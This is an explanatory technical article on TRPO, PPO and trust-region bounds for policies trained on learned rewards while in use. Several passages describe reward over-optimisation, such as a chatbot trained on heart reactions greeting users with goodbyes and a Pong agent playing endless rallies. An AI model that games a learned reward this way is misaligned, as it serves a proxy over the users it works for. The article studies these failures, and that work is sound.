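# Trust-region policy updates on learned rewards, and how they keep a system stable while it learns in use

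## What does it mean to train a policy on a learned reward while it is in use?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. Sometimes an engineer can write the reward as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. Nobody has such a formula for a helpful answer or a well-written function, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how good an action is. It learns from human ratings, comparisons between answers, or records of what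 users did. Its estimates are the learned reward on which the policy trains.

Many language models are trained this way before release, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A system can also keep learning from its users after release. Each update then changes a product that people already rely on, using data from an earlier version of it. Trust-region and proximal methods limit how far one update can move the policy, so that estimates made from recent data still roughly apply to the updated policy.

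### One cycle of a coding assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that suggests code while a developer types. The situation is the file around the cursor, the action is the suggestion, and the policy gives every possible suggestion a probability. The developer accepts the suggestion, edits it, or ignores it. The company logs all of this, fits a reward model to the reactions, and adjusts the policy so that suggestions with a high learned reward become more probable. It then serves the new version, whose suggestions produce the next batch of reactions.

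Users' reactions are messier than this makes them sound. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud, where users accept, partly rewrite or type over the tool's suggestions. To find out what a developer had wanted, it tracks the gap between the code before the cursor and the code after it until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding lines, then takes the code in the gap. Because developers often write several further blocks before they leave, a second language model cuts this code down to the single step the developer had needed. *Echo* trains directly on the corrected code, without a learned reward, but a company that fitted a reward model to the same logs would face the same noise.

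The behaviour policy is the version that produced the logged suggestions. Data is on-policy if it comes from the version the company is now updating, and off-policy if it comes from an older one. Some lag is hard to avoid, since developers take time to react and an optimiser usually takes several steps on each batch, which is slightly out of date after the first step.

A reference policy is a fixed policy, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began, from which the company measures total change. Lambert describes the usual training objective, which is the learned reward minus a penalty that grows with distance from the reference policy. Because the behaviour policy changes with every cycle, a policy can be very close to it after fifty small updates and still be far from the reference policy.

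How often the cycle repeats also varies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares several schedules. In offline training, the initial policy generates all the responses, and the developers fit the reward model to the resulting feedback before optimising the policy. In periodic training, they stop at intervals (every 400 batches of 64 prompts in these experiments), gather feedback on the latest policy's responses, and retrain both models from their starting points on all the feedback so far. In online training, they update both models after every batch. The feedback in these experiments came from a larger reward model simulating human raters, but the same schedules can be used with real users. A product that learns in use follows the periodic or online schedule.

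### A worked example with two actions

Suppose the assistant can offer only a short completion or a long one in some situation. The learned reward is the predicted chance that the developer accepts the suggestion. The true reward, which the company wants to raise, is the chance that the code is still there and working a month later. The company can observe the true reward only through slow and expensive checks.

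| | Short completion | Long completion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old policy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Learned reward | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True reward | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Under the old policy, the average learned reward is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34. An action's advantage is its score minus this average, which is −0.04 for the short completion and +0.16 for the long one. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, so the new policy suggests long completions twice as often.

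Two measures describe how far the policy has moved. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here it is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the average taken over actions drawn from the first distribution:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

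From new to old this gives 0.6 ln(0.75) + 0.4 ln(2) ≈ 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the other direction it gives about 0.092, so the order matters. Unlike total variation, KL divergence is also sensitive to how rare an action was. If the old policy had suggested long completions one time in a hundred, moving the same 0.2 of probability onto them would have given a KL divergence of 0.46 nats, with total variation still at 0.2. A policy has one distribution for every situation, so a distance between two policies is an average, or sometimes a maximum, over situations.

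### Fitting the learned reward

The simplest data consists of separate yes-or-no labels. The reward model outputs a probability p that the label is yes, and training minimises the cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the label is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. If the developer accepts a suggestion, the loss is 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% chance of acceptance and 2.3 if it predicted 10%, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

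*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a reward of this kind to heart reactions in Meta's AI chatbot. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers built a set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. A model trained on such a set can rank responses, but its raw output will be much higher than the real rate of hearts. The negative labels are also weak evidence, since many people who like an answer don't react to it.

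A learned reward can go wrong even if it predicts its labels perfectly. The developers in the table above, for example, might accept long completions because they look finished, then delete them a week later. Han and colleagues present hearts as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. They also found that new users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and continued use is itself only a proxy for being well served.

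The other common kind of data is a choice between two responses. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A gap of zero between two scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-scored option, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a learned reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

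In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players, asking people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. They chose comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. On the robotics tasks, fitting the learned reward to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to each clip's true total reward, though on Atari neither was consistently better. To allow for human error, they assumed that one answer in ten was random.

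The loss is a sum over examples in the dataset, whichever data the developers use. An action that never occurs in the dataset adds no term to the sum, so training doesn't correct its score. The reward model still scores it, by extrapolating from similar examples. Some of these scores will be too low and others too high, and an optimiser that maximises the score will tend to find the ones that are too high.

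Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model captured part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. In the chatbot work, users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A policy trained on the hearts sometimes said goodbye to people who had just said hello. Although farewells were common in the data, presumably few of them were replies to a greeting.

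### One action or many

So far each action has had one score, its immediate reward. Many tasks take several steps, and then what matters is the return, the sum of the rewards along the way:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. An assistant that completes one line needs only an immediate reward. An assistant that edits a program, runs the tests and edits again needs a return, because deleting a difficult test may look like progress at first but cause serious problems later. The advantage of an action is then its expected return minus the average expected return in that situation.

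A language model's response can be treated as one action or as a sequence of actions. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both views. In the first, called a contextual bandit, the whole response is a single action with a single score. In the second, each token is an action, and the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes earlier machine translation work that took the single-action view, in which researchers used sparse user feedback to improve a system while it was in use and counted each translated sentence as one action.

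Both views work because nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, since each new situation is just the old text with a token added. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that treating each token as an action is therefore unnecessary, especially as the reward model usually scores only the finished response. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), by contrast, favours rewards for individual tokens because the model generates text one token at a time.

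A small change in the probability of each token can produce a large change in the probability of the whole response, so it matters which of the two a limit on updates applies to. If an update makes every token in a 200-token response 1% more probable, the response as a whole becomes about 7.3 times more probable.

The single-score view also assumes that a response has no effect on the next prompt. Lambert explains that this is true in the standard set-up, where prompts come from a dataset, but it is not true in live use. In a coding assistant, accepted code becomes part of the file and so part of the next request. The chatbot's early goodbyes have a similar problem, because the heart scores only one message and leaves out the conversation that might have followed.

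### Three sources of instability

An operator who updates a policy in this way can run into trouble for three separate reasons.

One problem is that the surrogate objective becomes inaccurate when the new policy is too far from the behaviour policy. To choose an update, the optimiser needs an estimate of how a policy would score before anyone has served it. The surrogate objective provides this estimate by reweighting the behaviour policy's data. In the two-action example, long completions count double, because the new policy would suggest them twice as often, and short ones count for three quarters. But if the log holds a hundred suggestions, only about twenty are long, and doubling their weight magnifies whatever is unusual about them. In tasks with many steps, the new policy may also reach situations that are not in the log. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the behaviour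 policy for the surrogate to be reliable, and its radius is the largest distance allowed.

The learned reward can also be wrong, and this can do damage even when the surrogate is perfectly accurate. In the example, the surrogate predicts that the average learned reward will rise from 0.34 to 0.38 under the new policy, and it does once the policy is running, but the true reward falls from 0.28 to 0.26. Fresh on-policy data would not reveal the problem if the company scored it with the same reward model. An update that moved half as much probability would have lowered the true reward by 0.01 instead of 0.02, but the next update would push in the same direction. Further training that raises the learned reward while the true reward falls is called over-optimisation.

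Finally, the users or their tasks can change. For example, a new version of a software library can mean that suggestions developers welcomed in spring no longer compile in autumn. A reward model that was right in spring is then out of date. Even a frozen policy gets worse when this happens, although its distance from both its behaviour policy and its reference policy is zero.

Each of these can cause the same slow fall in the share of suggestions that developers keep, but different checks tell them apart. If the new version scores worse on the learned reward in use than the surrogate predicted, the surrogate is probably at fault. If it scores as predicted but does worse than the old version on the slow checks for working code over the same weeks, the learned reward is wrong. If the company has kept the old version running for a small share of users, and that version also does worse than it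 did in spring, the users or their tasks have changed, and no choice of radius would have prevented the fall.

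## Why is the surrogate objective only reliable near the current policy?

The surrogate objective estimates a new policy π's average return, J(π), from a log of the behaviour policy μ's actions. The derivation starts from an exact formula for the gain, J(π) − J(μ), and replaces the one quantity that nobody can measure in advance with one that the log contains.

### An exact formula for the gain

The formula is the performance difference identity, from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002):

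J(π) − J(μ) = E_π [A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here s and a are the situation and action at each step, and E_π is an average over what happens when π makes every choice. A is the advantage of each action if μ makes all later choices.

The proof uses V(s), μ's expected return from situation s. The advantage at step t is the average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). In the discounted sum, every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. This leaves π's return minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) averages to J(μ) because both policies start from the same situations. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* proves the same result by recursion, comparing the policies over one step and then applying the same comparison to the remaining steps.

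It follows that π cannot be worse than μ if its expected advantage is zero or more in every situation. But when advantages are estimated from data, π will usually do worse than μ in some situations, and its overall performance then depends on how often it reaches them. The log doesn't contain that frequency, because μ's actions determined which situations were recorded.

### Replacing the new policy's situations with the old one's

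The surrogate uses μ's situations anyway. It corrects each logged action with the probability ratio w = π(a|s) / μ(a|s):

L(π) = J(μ) + E_μ [w₀A(s₀, a₀) + γw₁A(s₁, a₁) + γ²w₂A(s₂, a₂) + …]

Each ratio corrects for the action at its own step and ignores the earlier actions that led there.

Suppose an assistant can make two edits to a program, one after the other. Either edit alone fixes a bug, but both together break the program. The return is 1 if the assistant makes exactly one edit and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The old policy makes each edit with probability 0.1, so it succeeds 18% of the time. The new policy makes each edit more often.

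| Probability of each edit under π | Surrogate's estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.46 | 0.18 |

The last estimate is a success rate of 146%, which is impossible. The old policy skipped the first edit 90% of the time, so the second edit was a good idea in most of the logged cases. A policy that nearly always makes the first edit should nearly always skip the second, but the surrogate still weights cases with and without the first edit by how often the old policy encountered them.

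If d is the increase in each probability, the predicted gain is 1.6d and the error is 2d². Doubling the step doubles the predicted gain and quadruples the error. This pattern is general. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true objective at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The slope alone does not determine how small the step must be.

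### A lower bound on the new policy's return

Kakade and Langford answered that question for one kind of update, in which the new policy mixes the old policy with another one and follows the other with probability α. Schulman and colleagues extended the answer to any two policies, with α as the largest total variation between them in any situation:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − [4εγ / (1 − γ)²] α²

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative.

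The square arises because the surrogate is wrong only when π both reaches different situations from μ and acts differently in them. If the policies differ by at most α everywhere, their choices can be paired so that they agree with probability at least 1 − α at each step, and the chance that they have chosen differently by step t is then at most tα. Advantages average to zero under μ, so π's expected advantage in any situation comes only from the cases where its choice differs from μ's, and is at most 2αε. Multiplying these two bounds gives the α², and summing over the discounted steps gives the factor γ/(1 − γ)². That factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, because a longer horizon gives the policies more time to diverge.

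When π equals μ, the right-hand side is exactly J(μ). Maximising it therefore gives a policy at least as good as μ, provided the advantages are exact. Schulman and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. They also say that the penalty in the formula would make the steps very small in practice, so their algorithm, TRPO, sets a fixed radius instead.

Another practical difficulty is that α is a maximum over all situations, including ones that the log doesn't contain. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a version that uses an average over μ's situations, which a log can supply:

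J(π) − J(μ) ≥ [1 / (1 − γ)] E [A(s, a) − (2γε_π / (1 − γ)) TV(s)]

The average is over situations from μ and actions from π. Total variation now appears without the square, but the penalty still falls roughly with the square of the distance, because ε_π, the largest expected advantage of π in any situation, also shrinks as π approaches μ. However, ε_π is still a maximum over situations, and a small average does not keep a maximum small. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the equivalent point for KL divergence in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, using a situation that occurs with probability p. If the policies differ by 1 nat there and agree everywhere else, the average divergence is p, which can be arbitrarily small while the maximum stays at 1.

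Most algorithms limit KL divergence, and these results apply to it because, by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2). In the earlier example of short and long completions, the KL divergences in the two directions, 0.105 and 0.092, give upper bounds of 0.23 and 0.21, and the total variation was 0.20. Either direction works because total variation is symmetric, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

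### When only the immediate reward counts

If γ is zero, the penalty is zero too. The situation arrives before the policy acts, so the file around the cursor is the same whichever policy is running. The ratios then correct everything that needs correcting:

Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) r(a)

The surrogate is now exact in expectation at any distance from μ, as long as μ gives nonzero probability to every action that π might take. This also holds for a language model when its whole response counts as one action with one score. In live use, the surrogate is exact only for that score and doesn't account for the response's effect on later requests.

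"In expectation" means on average over many possible logs, but an operator has only one. Suppose that log has 100 suggestions, and the short and long completions from the earlier example have learned rewards of 0.30 and 0.50. Moving 0.2 of probability onto long completions raises the average learned reward by 0.04, however often the old policy suggested them. If it suggested them 20% of the time, each one in the log has a ratio of 2, and the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.014. If it suggested them 1% of the time, the ratio is 21 and the standard error is 0.041, about the size of the gain. The operator would then need nearly nine times as much data to get the same precision as in the 20% case.

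In the 1% case, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many long completions happen to be in the log:

| Long completions in the log | Chance | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | −0.002 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.040 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.082 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.12 or more |

These figures are correct on average, but more than a third of logs would show no gain. An optimiser makes this worse because it searches many candidate policies and favours those that happen to score too high on the log.

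In the one-step case, a limit on the update is still useful in practice because it discourages large ratios and the noise they bring. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* takes a surrogate with one ratio for the whole response and subtracts a KL penalty, citing the trust-region bound, but the surrogate's expected value is correct without that penalty. The other remaining source of error is the learned reward.

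### A response as a thousand tokens

Whole-response ratios can become very noisy when responses are long, because each one is a product of token ratios. Suppose an update moves 0.001 of probability in the same way at each token of a 1,000-token response. If the probability moves between two tokens that each had probability 0.5, the whole-response ratio has a variance of about 0.004. If it moves onto a token that had probability 0.0001, the variance is about 21,000, even though the total variation per token is the same.

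*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives this variance as the reason for using a token-level surrogate, which adds the token ratios instead of multiplying them. If ρₜ is the ratio for token t and R is the reward for the whole response, the surrogate for the gain is

L′(π) = E_μ [R × Σ (ρₜ − 1)]

In the rare-token case, the sum has a variance of 10 instead of 21,000, but the estimate is no longer exact. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes it as a first-order approximation. If each ratio is 1 plus a small amount, their product is roughly 1 plus the sum of those amounts, but only while that sum is small. When every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more probable, the true ratio is 7.3 and the approximation gives 3.

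Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived what the approximation omits by changing μ into π one token at a time. The exact gain is a sum with one term per token. In the term for token t, μ generates the tokens before t, the probability of token t changes from its value under μ to its value under π, and π generates the tokens after t. The token-level surrogate uses μ to generate those later tokens too. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on this work, describes this as setting the ratio of all later tokens to one.

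An error therefore needs a change at one token and another change later on. A response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 such pairs. With ξ for the largest absolute reward and D for the largest total variation at any token, each pair can add at most 4ξD² to the error, which gives the maximum-distance bound:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

For the two edits, which behave like a two-token response, the penalty is 4d², twice the actual error of 2d². The bound guarantees an improvement for any edit probability between 0.1 and 0.5, with the largest guaranteed gain at 0.3. The new policy continues to outperform the old one until the probability reaches 0.9, so the bound is conservative here but still usable. With one token, T(T − 1) is zero and the penalty disappears, as it should.

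Qi and colleagues also give an average-distance bound. It uses S, the total variation added up over a response's tokens and averaged over μ's responses:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 4ξS

For a response of 1,000 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of at most 0.001 at each token, the maximum-distance penalty is 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.000001 = 1.998. No policy can gain more than 1, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement, even though the update moves at most a thousandth of the probability at each token. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward halves the penalty without changing any comparison between policies, but 0.999 is still nearly the full reward range. The average-distance penalty can be as high as 4.

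Qi and colleagues recommend the average-distance bound for long responses because it doesn't grow with the square of the length. However, the bound can never guarantee an improvement, which their paper does not mention. The surrogate L′ cannot exceed 2ξS, so subtracting 4ξS always leaves zero or less. The bound can only limit how large the loss is, and a simpler argument gives a limit at least as good, since policies that differ by S in total cannot differ by more than 2ξS in average reward.

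Li and colleagues reach the same maximum-distance formula and apply it to a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The penalty is 1,677, while the maximum reward is 1. They then derive tighter bounds, partly by using the fact that total variation can't exceed 1, however long the response. In their example, total variation is at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response, and the penalty falls from 839 to 4.1. They call this result non-vacuous, but 4.1 is still larger than any possible gain. If the whole-response limit of 0.05 is right, it gives a much more informative bound directly, because the average reward can't have moved by more than 0.05 in either direction.

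### What a loose bound is still good for

These penalties are so large because they assume the worst case, in which every pair of changes pushes the estimate in the same direction and the rewards are as extreme as possible. Real errors partly cancel. Achiam and colleagues report that trust-region updates usually improve the policy, although the algorithms only approximate the theory. The limits used in practice are also far looser than the theory supports. In one setting of their algorithm, Qi and colleagues block a token's update only when the total variation at that token exceeds 0.15. Putting 0.15 into their own bound for 1,000 tokens gives a penalty of about 45,000.

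The way the bounds scale is more useful than their values. Halving a small step halves the predicted gain and cuts the penalty to a quarter, so if the predicted gain is real, a small enough step will keep part of it. Doubling the length of a response roughly quadruples the maximum-distance penalty, so keeping the same guarantee requires roughly halving the limit on distance per token. For example, if the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.01 on responses of 1,000 tokens, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the total variation at each token is below about 0.00007.

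The quantity to limit is the distance between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that produced the data. Limiting the change in the network's parameters is not enough, because even a small change can alter the probabilities a great deal. Staying close to the reference policy is not enough either if a different policy produced the data. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the classical bound to justify maximising the surrogate within a radius, but the size of the radius has to be chosen by experiment.

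Achiam and colleagues show that if an update maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence within a fixed radius δ, the return can fall by at most √(2δ)γε_π/(1 − γ)². Leaving the policy unchanged is always allowed and has a predicted gain of zero, so the chosen update must have a predicted gain of at least zero. The return can therefore fall by no more than the penalty. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 13ε_π.

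### Which reward the guarantee covers

Every J, A, ε and ξ in these formulas refers to the reward the developers supplied to the algorithm. If they supplied a learned reward, the guarantee is that the learned reward will not fall, or will not fall by much. The proofs do not depend on how good the reward model is.

In the example of short and long completions, the surrogate is exact and the penalty is zero, yet the true reward falls. Qi and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a model on a learned reward with their own trust-region method. The learned reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the later versions scored worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside benchmark of open-ended answers, so they reported the version from step 150.

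## How do TRPO and PPO limit the size of an update?

According to the theory, the new policy should stay near the behaviour policy, but the radius has to be chosen by experiment. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) fixes a radius and computes the best step inside it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead changes the objective so that moving the policy far improves it little, and then uses an ordinary optimiser. PPO is simpler and takes less computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close.

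### TRPO: the best step inside a fixed radius

At each update, TRPO solves this problem:

maximise L(π) subject to average KL(μ‖π) ≤ δ

The average is over the situations in the log, and δ is the radius, which Schulman and colleagues set to 0.01 in their experiments. In their theory, the limit applies to the largest KL divergence in any situation, which requires a separate constraint for every situation. They could test that version only on the small task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average version.

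Even with one constraint, nobody can solve the problem exactly for a neural network, so TRPO uses two approximations that are accurate for small steps. Let x be the change in the network's parameters. The surrogate becomes a straight line, J(μ) + gᵀx, where g is the gradient, the list of the surrogate's slopes with respect to each parameter. The average KL divergence becomes a quadratic, ½xᵀFx, where F is the Fisher matrix, which holds the second derivatives of the KL divergence at the current policy. The quadratic has no linear term because KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. The best step is then

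x = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) F⁻¹g

Moving along F⁻¹g mostly changes the parameters that raise the surrogate without changing the action probabilities much. The square root scales the step x so that ½xᵀFx equals δ.

Multiplying every advantage by ten doesn't change the step TRPO proposes, because the factor cancels when TRPO scales the step to the trust-region radius. TRPO therefore proposes a step of the full radius however small the predicted gain is. If the learned rewards for two actions differ only because of noise, the proposed step is as long as it would be for a real difference.

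Schulman and colleagues used a network with 33,500 parameters for Atari games, so F had over a billion entries. They avoided storing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds F⁻¹g from a series of products of F with a vector. Ten iterations were enough, and they computed the products on a tenth of the data, which kept the extra computation to about the amount needed for the gradient itself.

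TRPO ends each update with a backtracking line search. It calculates the actual surrogate and KL divergence at the proposed policy, and shrinks the step until the surrogate has improved and the KL divergence is within δ. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues occasionally got steps that ruined the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same sequence.

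The coding assistant with two actions shows why the check matters. Suppose its only parameter is the log-odds of a long completion, which has a probability of 0.20. The Fisher matrix is the single number 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and with δ = 0.01 the formula gives a step of √(0.02 / 0.16) ≈ 0.354. This step raises the probability to 0.263, but the actual KL divergence is 0.0107, slightly over the limit, so TRPO rejects it. If TRPO shortens the step by a fifth, the probability rises to 0.249 with a KL divergence of 0.0068, and TRPO accepts the update. The earlier example, which moved the probability to 0.40, had a KL divergence of 0.092 measured in the same direction, about nine times the limit.

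Schulman and colleagues also compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an older method that updates the policy in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed radius. The older method did well on the two easier control tasks, but on the other two its simulated robots never learned to hop or walk forwards.

### PPO with an adaptive penalty

TRPO needs a specialized optimization procedure for each step, and it doesn't work with networks that include random noise or share parameters between the policy and other predictions. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposes two versions of a method that uses ordinary gradient steps and can make several passes, called epochs, over the same log.

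The first subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

L(π) − β × average KL(μ‖π)

A good value for β differs between tasks and changes during training, so the algorithm adjusts it after every update:

- If the measured KL divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β.
- If it is above the target multiplied by 1.5, double β.

With a target KL divergence of 0.01, β stays the same if an update's divergence is between about 0.0067 and 0.015. If an update reaches 0.04, β doubles for the next update, but the policy that moved too far stays in place. Schulman and colleagues found that updates far from the target were rare and that β adjusted quickly. In a product that learns in use, though, even one policy that moved too far would reach users unless the operator had a separate check.

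### PPO with clipping

The second version, which most people mean by PPO, has no explicit measure of distance. For each logged action with probability ratio w and advantage A, it maximises

min[wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. An advantage of +1 or −1 gives four cases outside them:

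| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the ratio towards 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the ratio towards 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

The gradient for an action becomes zero once the update has moved its probability by more than ε in the direction its advantage indicates. For example, if a good action is 50% more probable than it was before the update, making it 60% more probable does not increase the objective. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and moves it back. This happens because all actions share the same network, so an adjustment that improves one action's probability can worsen another's.

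The minimum preserves this pull. With the clipped term alone, a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.5 would have no gradient, so its ratio could stay there. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found that training failed without the minimum on every task in that comparison.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that the two versions of PPO, clipping and a KL penalty, have exactly the same gradient if the penalty has a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is a step function that changes at the edge of the clip range. Beyond the edge, the penalty cancels the sample's own gradient, which stops the sample from pushing the policy further out but doesn't pull the policy back.

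In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared both versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1:

| Limit on the update | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
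| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Every version with a limit scored far higher than the version without one, although the unlimited version's score was negative because it ended up much worse than random on one task. The limited versions differed much less from each other. The best fixed penalty scored within 0.02 of the best adaptive one, so these results are weak evidence that adapting β is worthwhile.

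### Why clipping doesn't enforce a distance

Clipping affects the gradient only after a ratio has left the range. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. The size of that step depends on the optimiser, mainly on the learning rate, the number that multiplies the gradient. In the two-action example, the gradient of the surrogate with respect to the log-odds is 0.032. With a learning rate of 100, which is far too high here, a single step raises the probability of long completions from 0.20 to 0.86. Long completions then have a ratio of 4.3 and a positive advantage, while short completions have a ratio of 0.18 and a negative advantage. Both gradients are zero, so the objective does not move the policy back.

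Other samples can also keep moving a ratio after it has left the range. Wang and colleagues prove that a small gradient step pushes a clipped sample's ratio further out whenever the batch's combined gradient points that way. This is common because similar samples tend to have similar gradients. Over a million samples, Wang and colleagues found that the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Many optimisers also use momentum, which keeps applying a sample's earlier gradients after clipping has set its current gradient to zero.

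Finally, clipping applies only to the actions in the log. Suppose an assistant has three possible suggestions, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log for some situation contains only the first. An update could leave the first at 0.5 and change the other two to 0.499 and 0.001. The logged action's ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is 0.91, about 90 times TRPO's radius of 0.01. As the last probability approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove this for any situation with at least three actions, and for the continuous actions of a robot. Language models have many more unlogged actions because their vocabularies are large.

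Limiting the probability ratio of every action would bound the change in the policy. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that if no ratio falls below 1 − ε, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is at most −ln(1 − ε), or 0.22 for ε = 0.2. The paper acknowledges that clipping does not meet this condition. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) similarly argues that bounding the ratios limits total variation, but its proposed range of 0.5 to 2 is loose because it allows a total variation of up to a third.

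Many implementations therefore add a stopping rule. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the program measures the KL divergence on each small batch and ends the update if the divergence exceeds a threshold. This prevents further steps in that update but does not undo the step that crossed the threshold.

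Wang and colleagues tried a stronger remedy called Truly PPO, which adds a KL penalty when the policy has moved more than a fixed distance from the old policy in a given situation and the move has improved the sample's score. The penalty can then outweigh the sample's gradient and push the policy back. Over the last 40% of training, Truly PPO averaged about 25% more reward than PPO on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and 15% more on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It did slightly worse on a swimming task.

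### What happens to the ratios in practice

Experiments on simulated robots confirm that PPO's probability ratios often leave the clip range. With ε = 0.2, Wang and colleagues found over 30% of ratios outside the range at the end of an update on three of their tasks. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on all of them.

However, Engstrom and colleagues found that the average KL divergence can stay small even when some probability ratios exceed PPO's limit. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the largest ratios exceeded the limit of 1.2, but the average KL divergence of well-tuned PPO stayed in line with the trust-region radius of 0.07 that they set for TRPO. TRPO also had ratios above 1.2. This is possible because a large ratio on a rare action barely affects KL divergence. If an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.004, its ratio is 4, but the KL divergence in that situation is only 0.0016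 nats.

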